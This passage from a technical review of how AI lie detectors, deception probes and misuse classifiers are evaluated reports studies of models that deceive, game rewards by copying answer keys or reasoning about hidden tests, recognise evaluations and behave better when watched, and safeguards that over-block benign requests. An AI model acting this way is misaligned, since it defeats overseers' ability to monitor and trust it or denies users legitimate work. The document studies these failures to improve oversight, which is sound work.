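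The same doubt applies to a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model may not have planned to fool anyone, so it isn't clear whether a deception probe should fire.

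Role play causes a second problem. Chat models are mostly honest by default, so researchers often get them to lie by giving them a role. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent whom the President questions about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written various MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. MASK would count a false reassurance to the President as dishonest, but the model may be saying it as an actor would, without trying to deceive anyone.

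An instruction can produce a false answer in a similar way. In an early version of another test, the user says that the correct answer to a virology question will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This admission makes it unlikely that the wrong answer was meant to deceive the user.

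The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, the researchers found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. If Gemini really believes it is Qwen in that conversation, it is being honest when it says so, and a tester who inferred its beliefs from an earlier conversation would wrongly label the answer dishonest.

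Smith and colleagues treat a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. This approach works fairly well for animals, because an observer can usually guess what an animal wants and infer from its actions what it believes. With a language model, the observer is unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the statements whose honesty is in question.

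They go on to discuss five workarounds and find each of them useful but insufficient. Other studies have now tried versions of all five.

### Labelling falsehoods instead of deception

The simplest workaround is to ignore intention and label an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model believes. This makes examples much easier to collect, but role play and changing beliefs remain a problem.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the role-play question by definition. They count anything that contradicts the model's answer as an ordinary assistant as a lie, even if it suits the part the model is playing, because the user reads the same false content either way. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered every question once as itself and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

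In the first version of the test, all the true answers followed the ordinary prompt and all the false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both true and false answers after the character prompt. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt |
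|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, including instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two rows show the 2025 probes. A probe that had learned to recognise a dishonest instruction would do about as badly as the first one did, because both answers now follow the same prompt. Another test suggests that the first probe also responds to obedience. Its AUROC fell to 0.170 when the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it.

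The last row shows the researchers' own probe, whose training data include cases where the model can obey only by giving a wrong answer. Including these cases removes the cues the researchers had thought of, but probably not all the others. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known cues, but got only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

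How bad these results are depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs is wrong by von Klinski and colleagues' standard, but it might be acceptable to someone looking for an intention to deceive.

Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric organised a lie-detection contest, Aletheia's Quest, that also defined a lie as a statement the model believes is false. EleutherAI, which entered the contest in July 2026, objects that this definition covers an answer in which the model says where Ankara really is, announces that it will now be deceptive, and then places the city in Luxembourg, even though no reader of the whole answer would come away with a false belief.

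Detectors can also score well on belief-based labels without examining the model's beliefs. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three other language models, acting as judges and reading only these conversations, told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, which would be little help with a secret that only the suspect model knows.

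### Taking labels from the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes contains an explicit plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues accept such plans as sound evidence of deception in current models. But testers who rely on them will label deceptive answers as honest when the model hasn't written down a plan. Operators would most need a probe for a model that had stopped writing down its plans, but a probe that responds only to the wording of a plan would pass this test and then fail on that model.

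Another workaround is to train a model to hold a secret belief and lie about it. But training can teach a model to say false things without changing what it believes, or change the belief so that the statement is no longer a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They then trained 13 models and checked each model's beliefs in its written reasoning. Some of these models believe that the user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, such a model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does. The translation is good evidence of the belief because the model acts on it in a task that isn't about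 gender.

The detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that came from prompts. On models trained to lie, the older probe design and the answer-probability classifier did about as well as guessing, and the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

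Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat circular. To prove that a model is lying, testers already need a way to detect the lie, so their test set can't include lies that no existing method reveals. Cooney and colleagues think detectors may still be useful as one tool among several in an audit, where a signal that only correlates with misbehaviour can be worth following up. They think testers are far from being able to claim with confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

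### Hoping that detectors generalise

A detector trained on simple, well-labelled lies might also catch complicated ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test this on strategic deception, though they don't predict that it will fail. Researchers can test whether a detector trained on one kind of simple lie also catches another kind, and so far the results are poor.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They recorded what a model believed by asking a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the apparent lies. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. Many of the errors involved sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and if the new answer happened to match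 the user's opinion, the original method counted it as a lie. GPT-5's labels are also uncertain, because its agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% to 100% across categories, with at most ten examples in each.

The detectors were fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3, not activation probes. Training on half the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained copy. Training on false claims of inability in one task helped with deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve claimed inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned surface features of each setting. They also concede that some labels may still be wrong, since a model playing a company spokesperson may believe the company's story while in that role.

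Activation probes had similar trouble after Aletheia's Quest, when EleutherAI tested its five remaining linear probes on 28 datasets with 6,168 examples. Each probe did very well on some datasets but scored below 0.5 on at least one, by a statistically significant margin. Random labelling errors can't explain the scores below 0.5, because they only pull a score towards 0.5. Either the probes' signals meant something different in those settings, or the labels were systematically wrong.

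During the contest, EleutherAI's entry that could read activations had a mean AUROC of 0.945, and its text-only entry had 0.926. The entry with access to activations still used a linear probe only when the conversation included tool use and the text judge had found no factual claim to check.

### Labelling what an agent does

Agents leave better evidence because a tester can compare what they report with a log of what they did, such as which files they opened and which tests failed. *AgentDecept* (2026) builds its labels this way and trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The labels still need care, since an agent may leave out a failed test because it lost track of it rather than to deceive. Smith and colleagues expect such confounders to be more common in realistic settings than in staged ones.

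Clear cases of reward hacking are easier to label than deception because the label doesn't depend on what the agent believed. If an agent copies the answer key, the copying appears in the log. Goodfire examined three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking also include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a remembered solution. These categories are looser than copying an answer key, so a stricter definition would probably give lower rates.

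Goodfire built its detection signal by averaging activations over two groups of simple synthetic code examples and taking the difference. To check what the resulting direction means, the team looked at the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who tune their machines to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

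These passages suggest that the direction is related to cheating, but they only discuss cheating and aren't examples of it. A tester would want to know whether the probe also fires when an agent notices a flaw in the grading and reports it.

Goodfire says its probes catch cases that monitors reading the model's reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. Testing the first claim requires labels from a third source, such as the log, because a case that only the probe flags could instead be a false alarm. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells monitoring tools, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

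### Four checks on one probe

Even with good labels, a probe may add nothing to what a monitor that needs less compute already detects. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes four checks to make before crediting an internal signal, and one of the paper's probes illustrates them. The probe reads Qwen2.5-7B's activations while the model processes a programming problem and a submitted solution, and estimates whether the solution contains a backdoor. The labels are unusually good because the dataset's backdoors are verified to work. The test set has 744 pairs of honest and backdoored solutions.

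1. **Does the model's output already suffice?** Asking Qwen for a suspicion score gave an AUROC of 0.786. A classifier that used the probabilities of all ten possible scores reached 0.830. The probe reached 0.979, so it had found something that the answers didn't show.
2. **Does the input already suffice?** A classifier trained on words and characters in the problem and code reached 0.868. That rules out simple differences in wording, though a stronger program for analysing code might do better.
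3. **Does the signal survive without a request for a verdict?** The 0.979 comes from a neutral prompt that doesn't mention monitoring. A second probe, which read activations next to a request for a verdict, got 0.953. The signal therefore doesn't depend on asking Qwen to judge the code.
4. **Does it work under the intended policy?** The test set is half attacks, so both probes could easily fill a short audit list with real backdoors. Erramilli made the test more realistic by resampling it so that 1% of submissions were attacks and auditors could inspect 2%.

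The table shows how many of about 15 backdoors escaped under that policy, on average, for Qwen2.5-7B and for two other models on which Erramilli repeated the test.

| Monitor | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, neutral prompt | 2.65 | 4.95 | 6.60 |
| Probe, prompt asking for a verdict | 3.94 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| Classifier on output scores | 9.15 | 4.42 | 5.12 |
| Classifier on text | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
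| Basic request for a score | 11.85 | 14.93 | 12.22 |

The neutral probe passes all four checks on Qwen2.5-7B. It fails the first check on the other two models because it lets through more backdoors than a classifier that uses only output scores. Results from one model evidently can't replace a test on another, even within the Qwen family.

Another of Erramilli's tasks shows why the last check can't rely on AUROC. Probes were used to detect requests that exceeded a user's permissions, with a limited budget for blocking and review. One probe separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly (AUROC 1). Multiplying its score by the severity of the requested operation lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but reduced the average loss from 3.33 to 2.16, because the budget then went to unauthorised deletions before unauthorised reads. Weighting Qwen's own output scores the same way reduced the loss to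 1.74, almost the lowest possible, so this probe was unnecessary.

Erramilli says the checks don't establish deception, intent or hidden knowledge. The backdoor probe classifies code that the model is reading, so its success doesn't show that a probe could detect whether a model had planted a backdoor on purpose.

### When the model recognises the test

Even if testers had a scenario that reliably tempted a model to deceive, the model might recognise the scenario as a test and behave well. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, calls a model's ability and tendency to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". It compares the problem to the Hawthorne effect in psychology, where people act differently because they know someone is observing them.

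Models' awareness of being tested has already spoiled some tests. Anthropic omitted the full results of three scenarios, about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone, from its Claude Haiku 4.5 system card because the model often said that it was in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that rates of such awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Hobbhahn's team found that removing reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, while inserting it reduced covert misbehaviour.

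A model that recognises a test may answer honestly, which makes test cases for a deception probe hard to label. Suppose testers stage 1,000 chances to deceive, and the model recognises 300 as tests and answers honestly, but deceives in the other 700. If the testers label every scenario as deception, even a perfect probe will appear to miss 30% of it. If they label by the model's behaviour, they measure the miss rate only on the 700 scenarios that the model didn't recognise as tests. That rate may be a poor guide to how often the probe would miss deception by a model that deceives while watching for tests.

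Testers can't rely on the output to show every case that a model recognised as a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a probe to find a direction in the activations of each of six open models that separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers would. The direction may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions, which a model can represent without concluding that it is being tested. According to a LessWrong post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, interpretability work showed more directly that at least one model, Claude Mythos, recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

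One possible remedy is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and see what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests until researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, which raised the rate to about 8%. The steering may also have weakened the model's good behaviour directly, so 8% may not be its true rate.

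*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified 5,000 neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was in a test, and fixed each one at its average activity over the rest of the reasoning. Before the intervention, 12.6% to 51.8% of answers mentioned testing, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterward, at most 1.4% did. As a side effect, the model QwQ-32B refused fewer harmful requests, even in answers that had never mentioned a test. The loss of those mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that points along a known refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back and mentions of testing stayed rare. The same neurons evidently contribute to both refusals and mentions of testing, so suppressing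 them doesn't show how the model would behave if it merely believed the situation was real.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that testers should record how a model describes the test, because different descriptions are associated with different behaviour.

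A probe can also learn to detect staged scenarios instead of deception if the deceptive examples come from elaborate scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary chat. To check for this, testers can add similar staged scenarios in which the model has no reason to deceive.

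## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Even a probe that ranks labelled cases almost perfectly needs a threshold, the score at which it fires. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, then check whether real users get about that many.

### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

The simplest method starts with a tolerable false-alarm rate. An engineer runs the probe on a large set of harmless conversations, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that only the tolerated share scores above it. That threshold then determines the miss rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used this method for its comparisons, with a tolerance of 0.1% of WildChat.

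When the tolerated false alarm rate is 0.1%, the threshold depends on very few conversations. In a set of 10,000, 0.1% is ten conversations, so the threshold falls between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. Another 10,000 conversations from the same source would have a different top ten. The true false alarm rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18% through chance alone.

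Conversations from a different source can move the rate further. Anthropic's older pair of text classifiers was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and refused 0.073% of production traffic. A newer text classifier with the same WildChat setting refused 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but rates can also rise, and by much more. A MultiMax probe that Kramár and colleagues tested fired on 1.12% of ordinary short prompts and 82.14% of ordinary long ones.

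### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The trigger catches 90% of harmful exchanges and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of harmless ones. It therefore raises 900 true alarms on the 1,000 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 false alarms on the 9,999,000 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

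If $\pi$ is the harmful share of traffic, $r$ the share of harmful cases caught and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies the same trigger to 10 million exchanges with different amounts of harm.

| Harmful share | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |
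| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Many test sets look like the top row because testers want enough attacks to measure the miss rate. If 99.9% of alarms on such a set are correct, that figure mostly reflects how many attacks the set contains.

Catching more harmful exchanges hardly improves the third row. Even if the trigger caught all of them, only 17% of alarms would be correct. Halving the false alarm rate instead would raise the figure to 26%, and a false alarm rate of 0.009% would be needed for half of the alarms to be correct.

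Operators rarely know what share of their traffic is harmful, and in some cases it may be close to zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. If all 133 million chats were harmless, a trigger with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would have raised about 66,500 false alarms.

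### Putting a price on each error

An engineer can also give each kind of error a weight and pick the threshold with the lowest total. Kramár and colleagues minimize

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives.

These weights apply to rates, and the two rates cover very different numbers of exchanges. In the 10 million exchanges above, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 alarms, while one point of misses is ten attacks. Weighting the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate therefore equates 100,000 false alarms with 100 missed attacks, which makes a missed attack about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 exchange in a million were harmful, the same weights would make it 100,000 times as bad.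 An operator who chooses weights without estimating how common harm is can't tell how bad they make a missed attack relative to a false alarm.

The weight of 2 for hard negatives has no effect on the threshold, because the team chose thresholds on validation data that had no hard negatives. That data contained ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so only the ratio of 50 to 5 mattered. Hard negatives do affect the test score that the team used to compare designs.

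Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high, and published both sets of results. The table compares the two sets for the rolling-means probe the team selected.

| Test set | Error counted | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarms | 1.23% | 0.37% |
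| Short hard negatives | False alarms | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.46% | 69.61% |

On 10 million short prompts containing 1,000 attacks, the right-hand column would mean about 49,000 fewer false alarms and 81 more missed attacks, or roughly 600 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The weight of 5 is better for an operator who thinks a missed attack is worse than 600 false alarms. Otherwise, the weight of 1 is better.

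The weights also affect how the classifiers rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest test error of any single classifier when misses are weighted 5, but it ranks eighth when they are weighted 1, even though its answers are the same. With misses weighted 1, a plain attention probe ranks third despite missing 92% of long attacks, because good results elsewhere offset that failure in the average. During the AlphaEvolve search, the team instead scored each design by its largest weighted error, which makes such a failure hard to overlook.

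The published scores don't follow directly from the formula. Applying the weights to the nine error rates given for the selected probe yields 4.2%, but the paper reports 2.64%, so the reported score must combine the test sets in some other way. The individual error rates are safer to rely on than the combined score.

### How many test cases it takes

Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless cases. If its true false alarm rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

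$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Testers need about 6,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%, and 300 attacks without a miss to show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

Each false alarm raises the upper bound on the false alarm rate. One in $n$ cases gives a bound of about $4.7/n$, two give $6.3/n$ and five give $10.5/n$. The smallest possible test allows no false alarms, so it rejects many good probes. A probe with a true false alarm rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the permitted rate, has a 45% chance of raising a false alarm in 6,000 cases. A test with 21,000 cases that allows up to five false alarms gives the same confidence, and that probe passes it 98% of the time.

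Published test sets are often far smaller. Every false alarm rate that Kramár and colleagues report for harmless multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the set apparently has 61 conversations. The selected probe fired on 11.48% of them, or seven. The usual formula for the variance of such a rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}$$

This gives a margin of about eight percentage points either way. With a miss weight of 1, three of the probes raised no false alarms on this set. The formula then gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong for 61 conversations. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the false-alarm rate.

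The team used the variance formula for its language model classifiers, but its error bars for probes show how much the result would change if the team trained another 100 seeds and picked the best. These error bars don't include how much the result would vary with a different test set, so they can make a probe's error rate look more certain than it is.

All of these bounds assume independent cases. Kramár and colleagues built their jailbreak test set by applying a list of known jailbreaks to the same short attacks, and a probe that misses an attack in one wrapping will often miss it in others. If each attack appears $m$ times and the results for its versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth about

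$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 300 attacks in ten versions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases are worth about 545. No misses among them would bound the miss rate at 0.55%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 unrelated attacks.

The bounds also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. For harmless traffic, an operator can come close by sampling recent conversations. Attacks can't be sampled this way, because people who want to get past the trigger will look for attacks that the testers didn't think of. If the trigger catches all 300 attacks from one team, that team's next attack would probably fail too, but the 95% confidence doesn't extend to attacks from anyone else.

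### Shadow deployment

Live traffic solves the sampling problem for false alarms and provides enough cases to measure their rate. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 exchanges, which a large service can collect quickly.

In a shadow deployment, engineers run the new trigger on live traffic but disconnect it from any action. They first freeze the probe and its thresholds so that the results describe one fixed system. The monitored model answers users as usual, with existing safeguards active, while the new system records a score for each exchange and the decision it would have made. In a cascade, the second classifier must also run, because the probe's escalations alone don't show how many exchanges would end in a refusal. Engineers then count the would-be refusals, measure the added computation and delay, and have reviewers label a sample of the flagged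 exchanges. If the results lead them to change a threshold, they need to check the new one on fresh traffic. They connect the trigger to the action only after these checks.

Users don't know about the shadow run, so it can't show how they would react to a refusal. Someone whose request was refused might rephrase it several times and trigger more refusals. In the shadow run, the conversation continues past the point where the real system would have stopped it, so later flags may never occur in actual use.

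Anthropic ran its two-stage probe system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. That is a drop of almost 87%, but the paper also gives production figures for three other systems:

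| System | Uses a probe? | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, as reported in 2025 | No | 0.38% |
| Same design, as rebuilt for the new paper | No | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | No | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | No | 0.036% |
| Production system | Yes | 0.050% |

Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% came before Anthropic added a probe. The production system, which uses the probe, refuses about a third less often than the rebuilt version of the old design. It refuses more often than the two-stage cascade of text classifiers, but it needs an eighth of the computation and did better in red teaming. The 0.036% refusal rate in the abstract for the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* is for the text-only cascade, not the probe system. The systems were built for different Claude models,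 so differences of a hundredth of a percentage point may not mean much.

### What a flag rate leaves out

The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries flagged, harmful and harmless together. Anthropic's announcement of the system applied the figure to harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused. The relationship is

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

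Consider a system that catches 90% of harmful queries and flags 0.05% of all queries. If 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, the false alarm rate is 0.041%, and four in five flags are mistakes. If 1 query in 2,000 is harmful, the false alarm rate is 0.005%, and only one in ten is. A flag rate can rise because the classifier got worse or because more people attacked the service that month.

When harm is rare, the flag rate sets an upper limit on the false alarm rate, but finding the actual rate requires people to review flagged queries. Ten million queries would produce 5,000 flags. Reviewing a random 400 of them would show what share are mistakes to within about five percentage points, if reviewers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

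Reviewers can't find misses the same way. In the earlier example, the 100 harmful exchanges that the trigger misses are among almost 10 million it didn't flag. A random sample of 300,000 unflagged exchanges would contain about three of the misses. To find more, the operator needs a second detector that picks out suspicious exchanges independently of the first.

### Self-assessment as a second detector

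Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a short instruction after each answer prompts Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that it adds less than 2% to the computation and that users never see it.

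On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier (a language model with detailed instructions) flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Some of the false alarms may also be harmful conversations that only self-assessment flagged.

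A false alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, since it means 100,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges. Anthropic uses the assessments offline instead. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. Grouping makes a noisy detector much more useful. An ordinary account with 100 conversations would average one false alarm, and if false alarms were independent, its chance of getting ten would be less than one in 10 million. False alarms aren't fully independent, because a customer such as a toxicology lab asks similar questions all day, but a reviewer who sees the whole account can usually recognise such a customer.

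In one case, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Zhang and colleagues say that, in general, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Testing the other detectors on known attacks couldn't have revealed that they were missing this misuse.

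The same approach can estimate a probe's miss rate. Suppose reviewers confirm that 500 of the conversations flagged by self-assessment are harmful, and the probe caught 450 of them. Its estimated miss rate is 10%. This estimate is accurate only if the two detectors don't tend to miss the same conversations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful conversations are in a cipher that neither detector can read. The probe catches the other 800, and self-assessment catches 500 of those. The probe then appears to have missed nothing, although its true miss rate is 20%. One customer with 100,000 violations would also distort the estimate, because the probe would probably catch or miss nearly all of them.

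O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues against relying on a model's self-assessment because a jailbreak good enough to make the model cooperate may also make it classify the exchange as harmless. A separate moderation model understands less of the context, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it. This is a fairly strong objection to using self-assessment to check a probe, since both depend on how the same model processes the same conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some evidence for using a separate text classifier instead. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the rankings from a probe and a text classifier were less similar than those from two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the text classifier share fewer mistakes.

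An advantage of self-assessment is that it can catch kinds of harm the probe's designers didn't anticipate. When Anthropic removed all the cyberattack or fraud examples from the training data, self-assessment's catch rate for the missing category hardly fell. However, its quality depends on the model. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false alarm rate of 1%. An operator with a small model would need a different second detector.

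Self-assessment also did poorly at blocking attacks in real time, lowering the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. When it is used offline, attackers have no blocks to work around. This also helps the measurement, because the flagged conversations show what attackers do when they don't know they've been detected.

### What false alarms cost users

Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The 0.05% rate for Sonnet 4.5 is per exchange, and a session contains many exchanges, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering the safeguards, a session of 20 exchanges has about a 1% chance. Reaching 5% would take a rate of about 0.26% per exchange. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity, while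 the Sonnet 4.5 system focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

An agent that reads a lot of outside material during a session has more chances to trigger a fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe-based cascade on Claude Opus 5 that checks files, search results, memory and the output of connected tools. A user can therefore lose access to the stronger model because of a web page the agent opened.

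The average also obscures differences between groups of users. If biologists and security engineers accounted for a tenth of sessions and nearly all of the fallbacks, a rate of 5% overall would mean that about half of their sessions triggered one. Some other users were affected too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch, but not a couple of days later.

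According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, had 60% fewer false positives from its cyber safeguards and that its biology safeguards fired 85% less often on benign questions. Raising a threshold would also produce reductions like these while increasing misses, so the miss rate should be reported too. A policy change also complicates the comparison. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 did not, so a block that counted as correct in June could count as a false alarm in September.

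According to the system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and the classifiers will still block some benign uses. Anthropic expects them to trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's.

Anthropic's benchmarks give a rough idea of how much false alarms can lower a model's score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The benchmark's 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance, but not cybersecurity, so these interventions were presumably false alarms.

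The 5.1-point gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, but the comparison is probably more precise because both models attempted the same tasks. Anthropic could also see where the safeguards intervened. The footnote's wording suggests that the benchmark used older safeguards, so users of the released model may lose less performance.

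A reader also can't work out from the gap how often the safeguards fired. Assuming Mythos 5.1 would have solved the interrupted tasks at its usual rate, the safeguards interrupted about 8% of all tasks if every interrupted task scored zero, or about 24% if a weaker model took over and solved 40% of them. Anthropic did score interrupted tasks as zero on two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, which overstates the loss to anyone who would have received a usable answer from the fallback model.

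## When use differs from the test

An error rate holds for the conversations and model version on which testers measured it. It can change when users start pasting in whole code repositories or the developer fine-tunes the model. Researchers call such a difference between test and use a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues call it the main obstacle to preparing their probes for Gemini, and they built their test sets around it.

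### Test sets that differ on purpose

The simplest way to test a probe is to shuffle one collection of prompts, train on most of it and test on the rest. That shows how the probe handles more prompts of the same kind. Kramár and colleagues instead used three sets with no prompts in common. They fitted each probe on the training set, chose its threshold and seed using the validation set, and reported errors on the test set, which included kinds of prompts missing from the other two.

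| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
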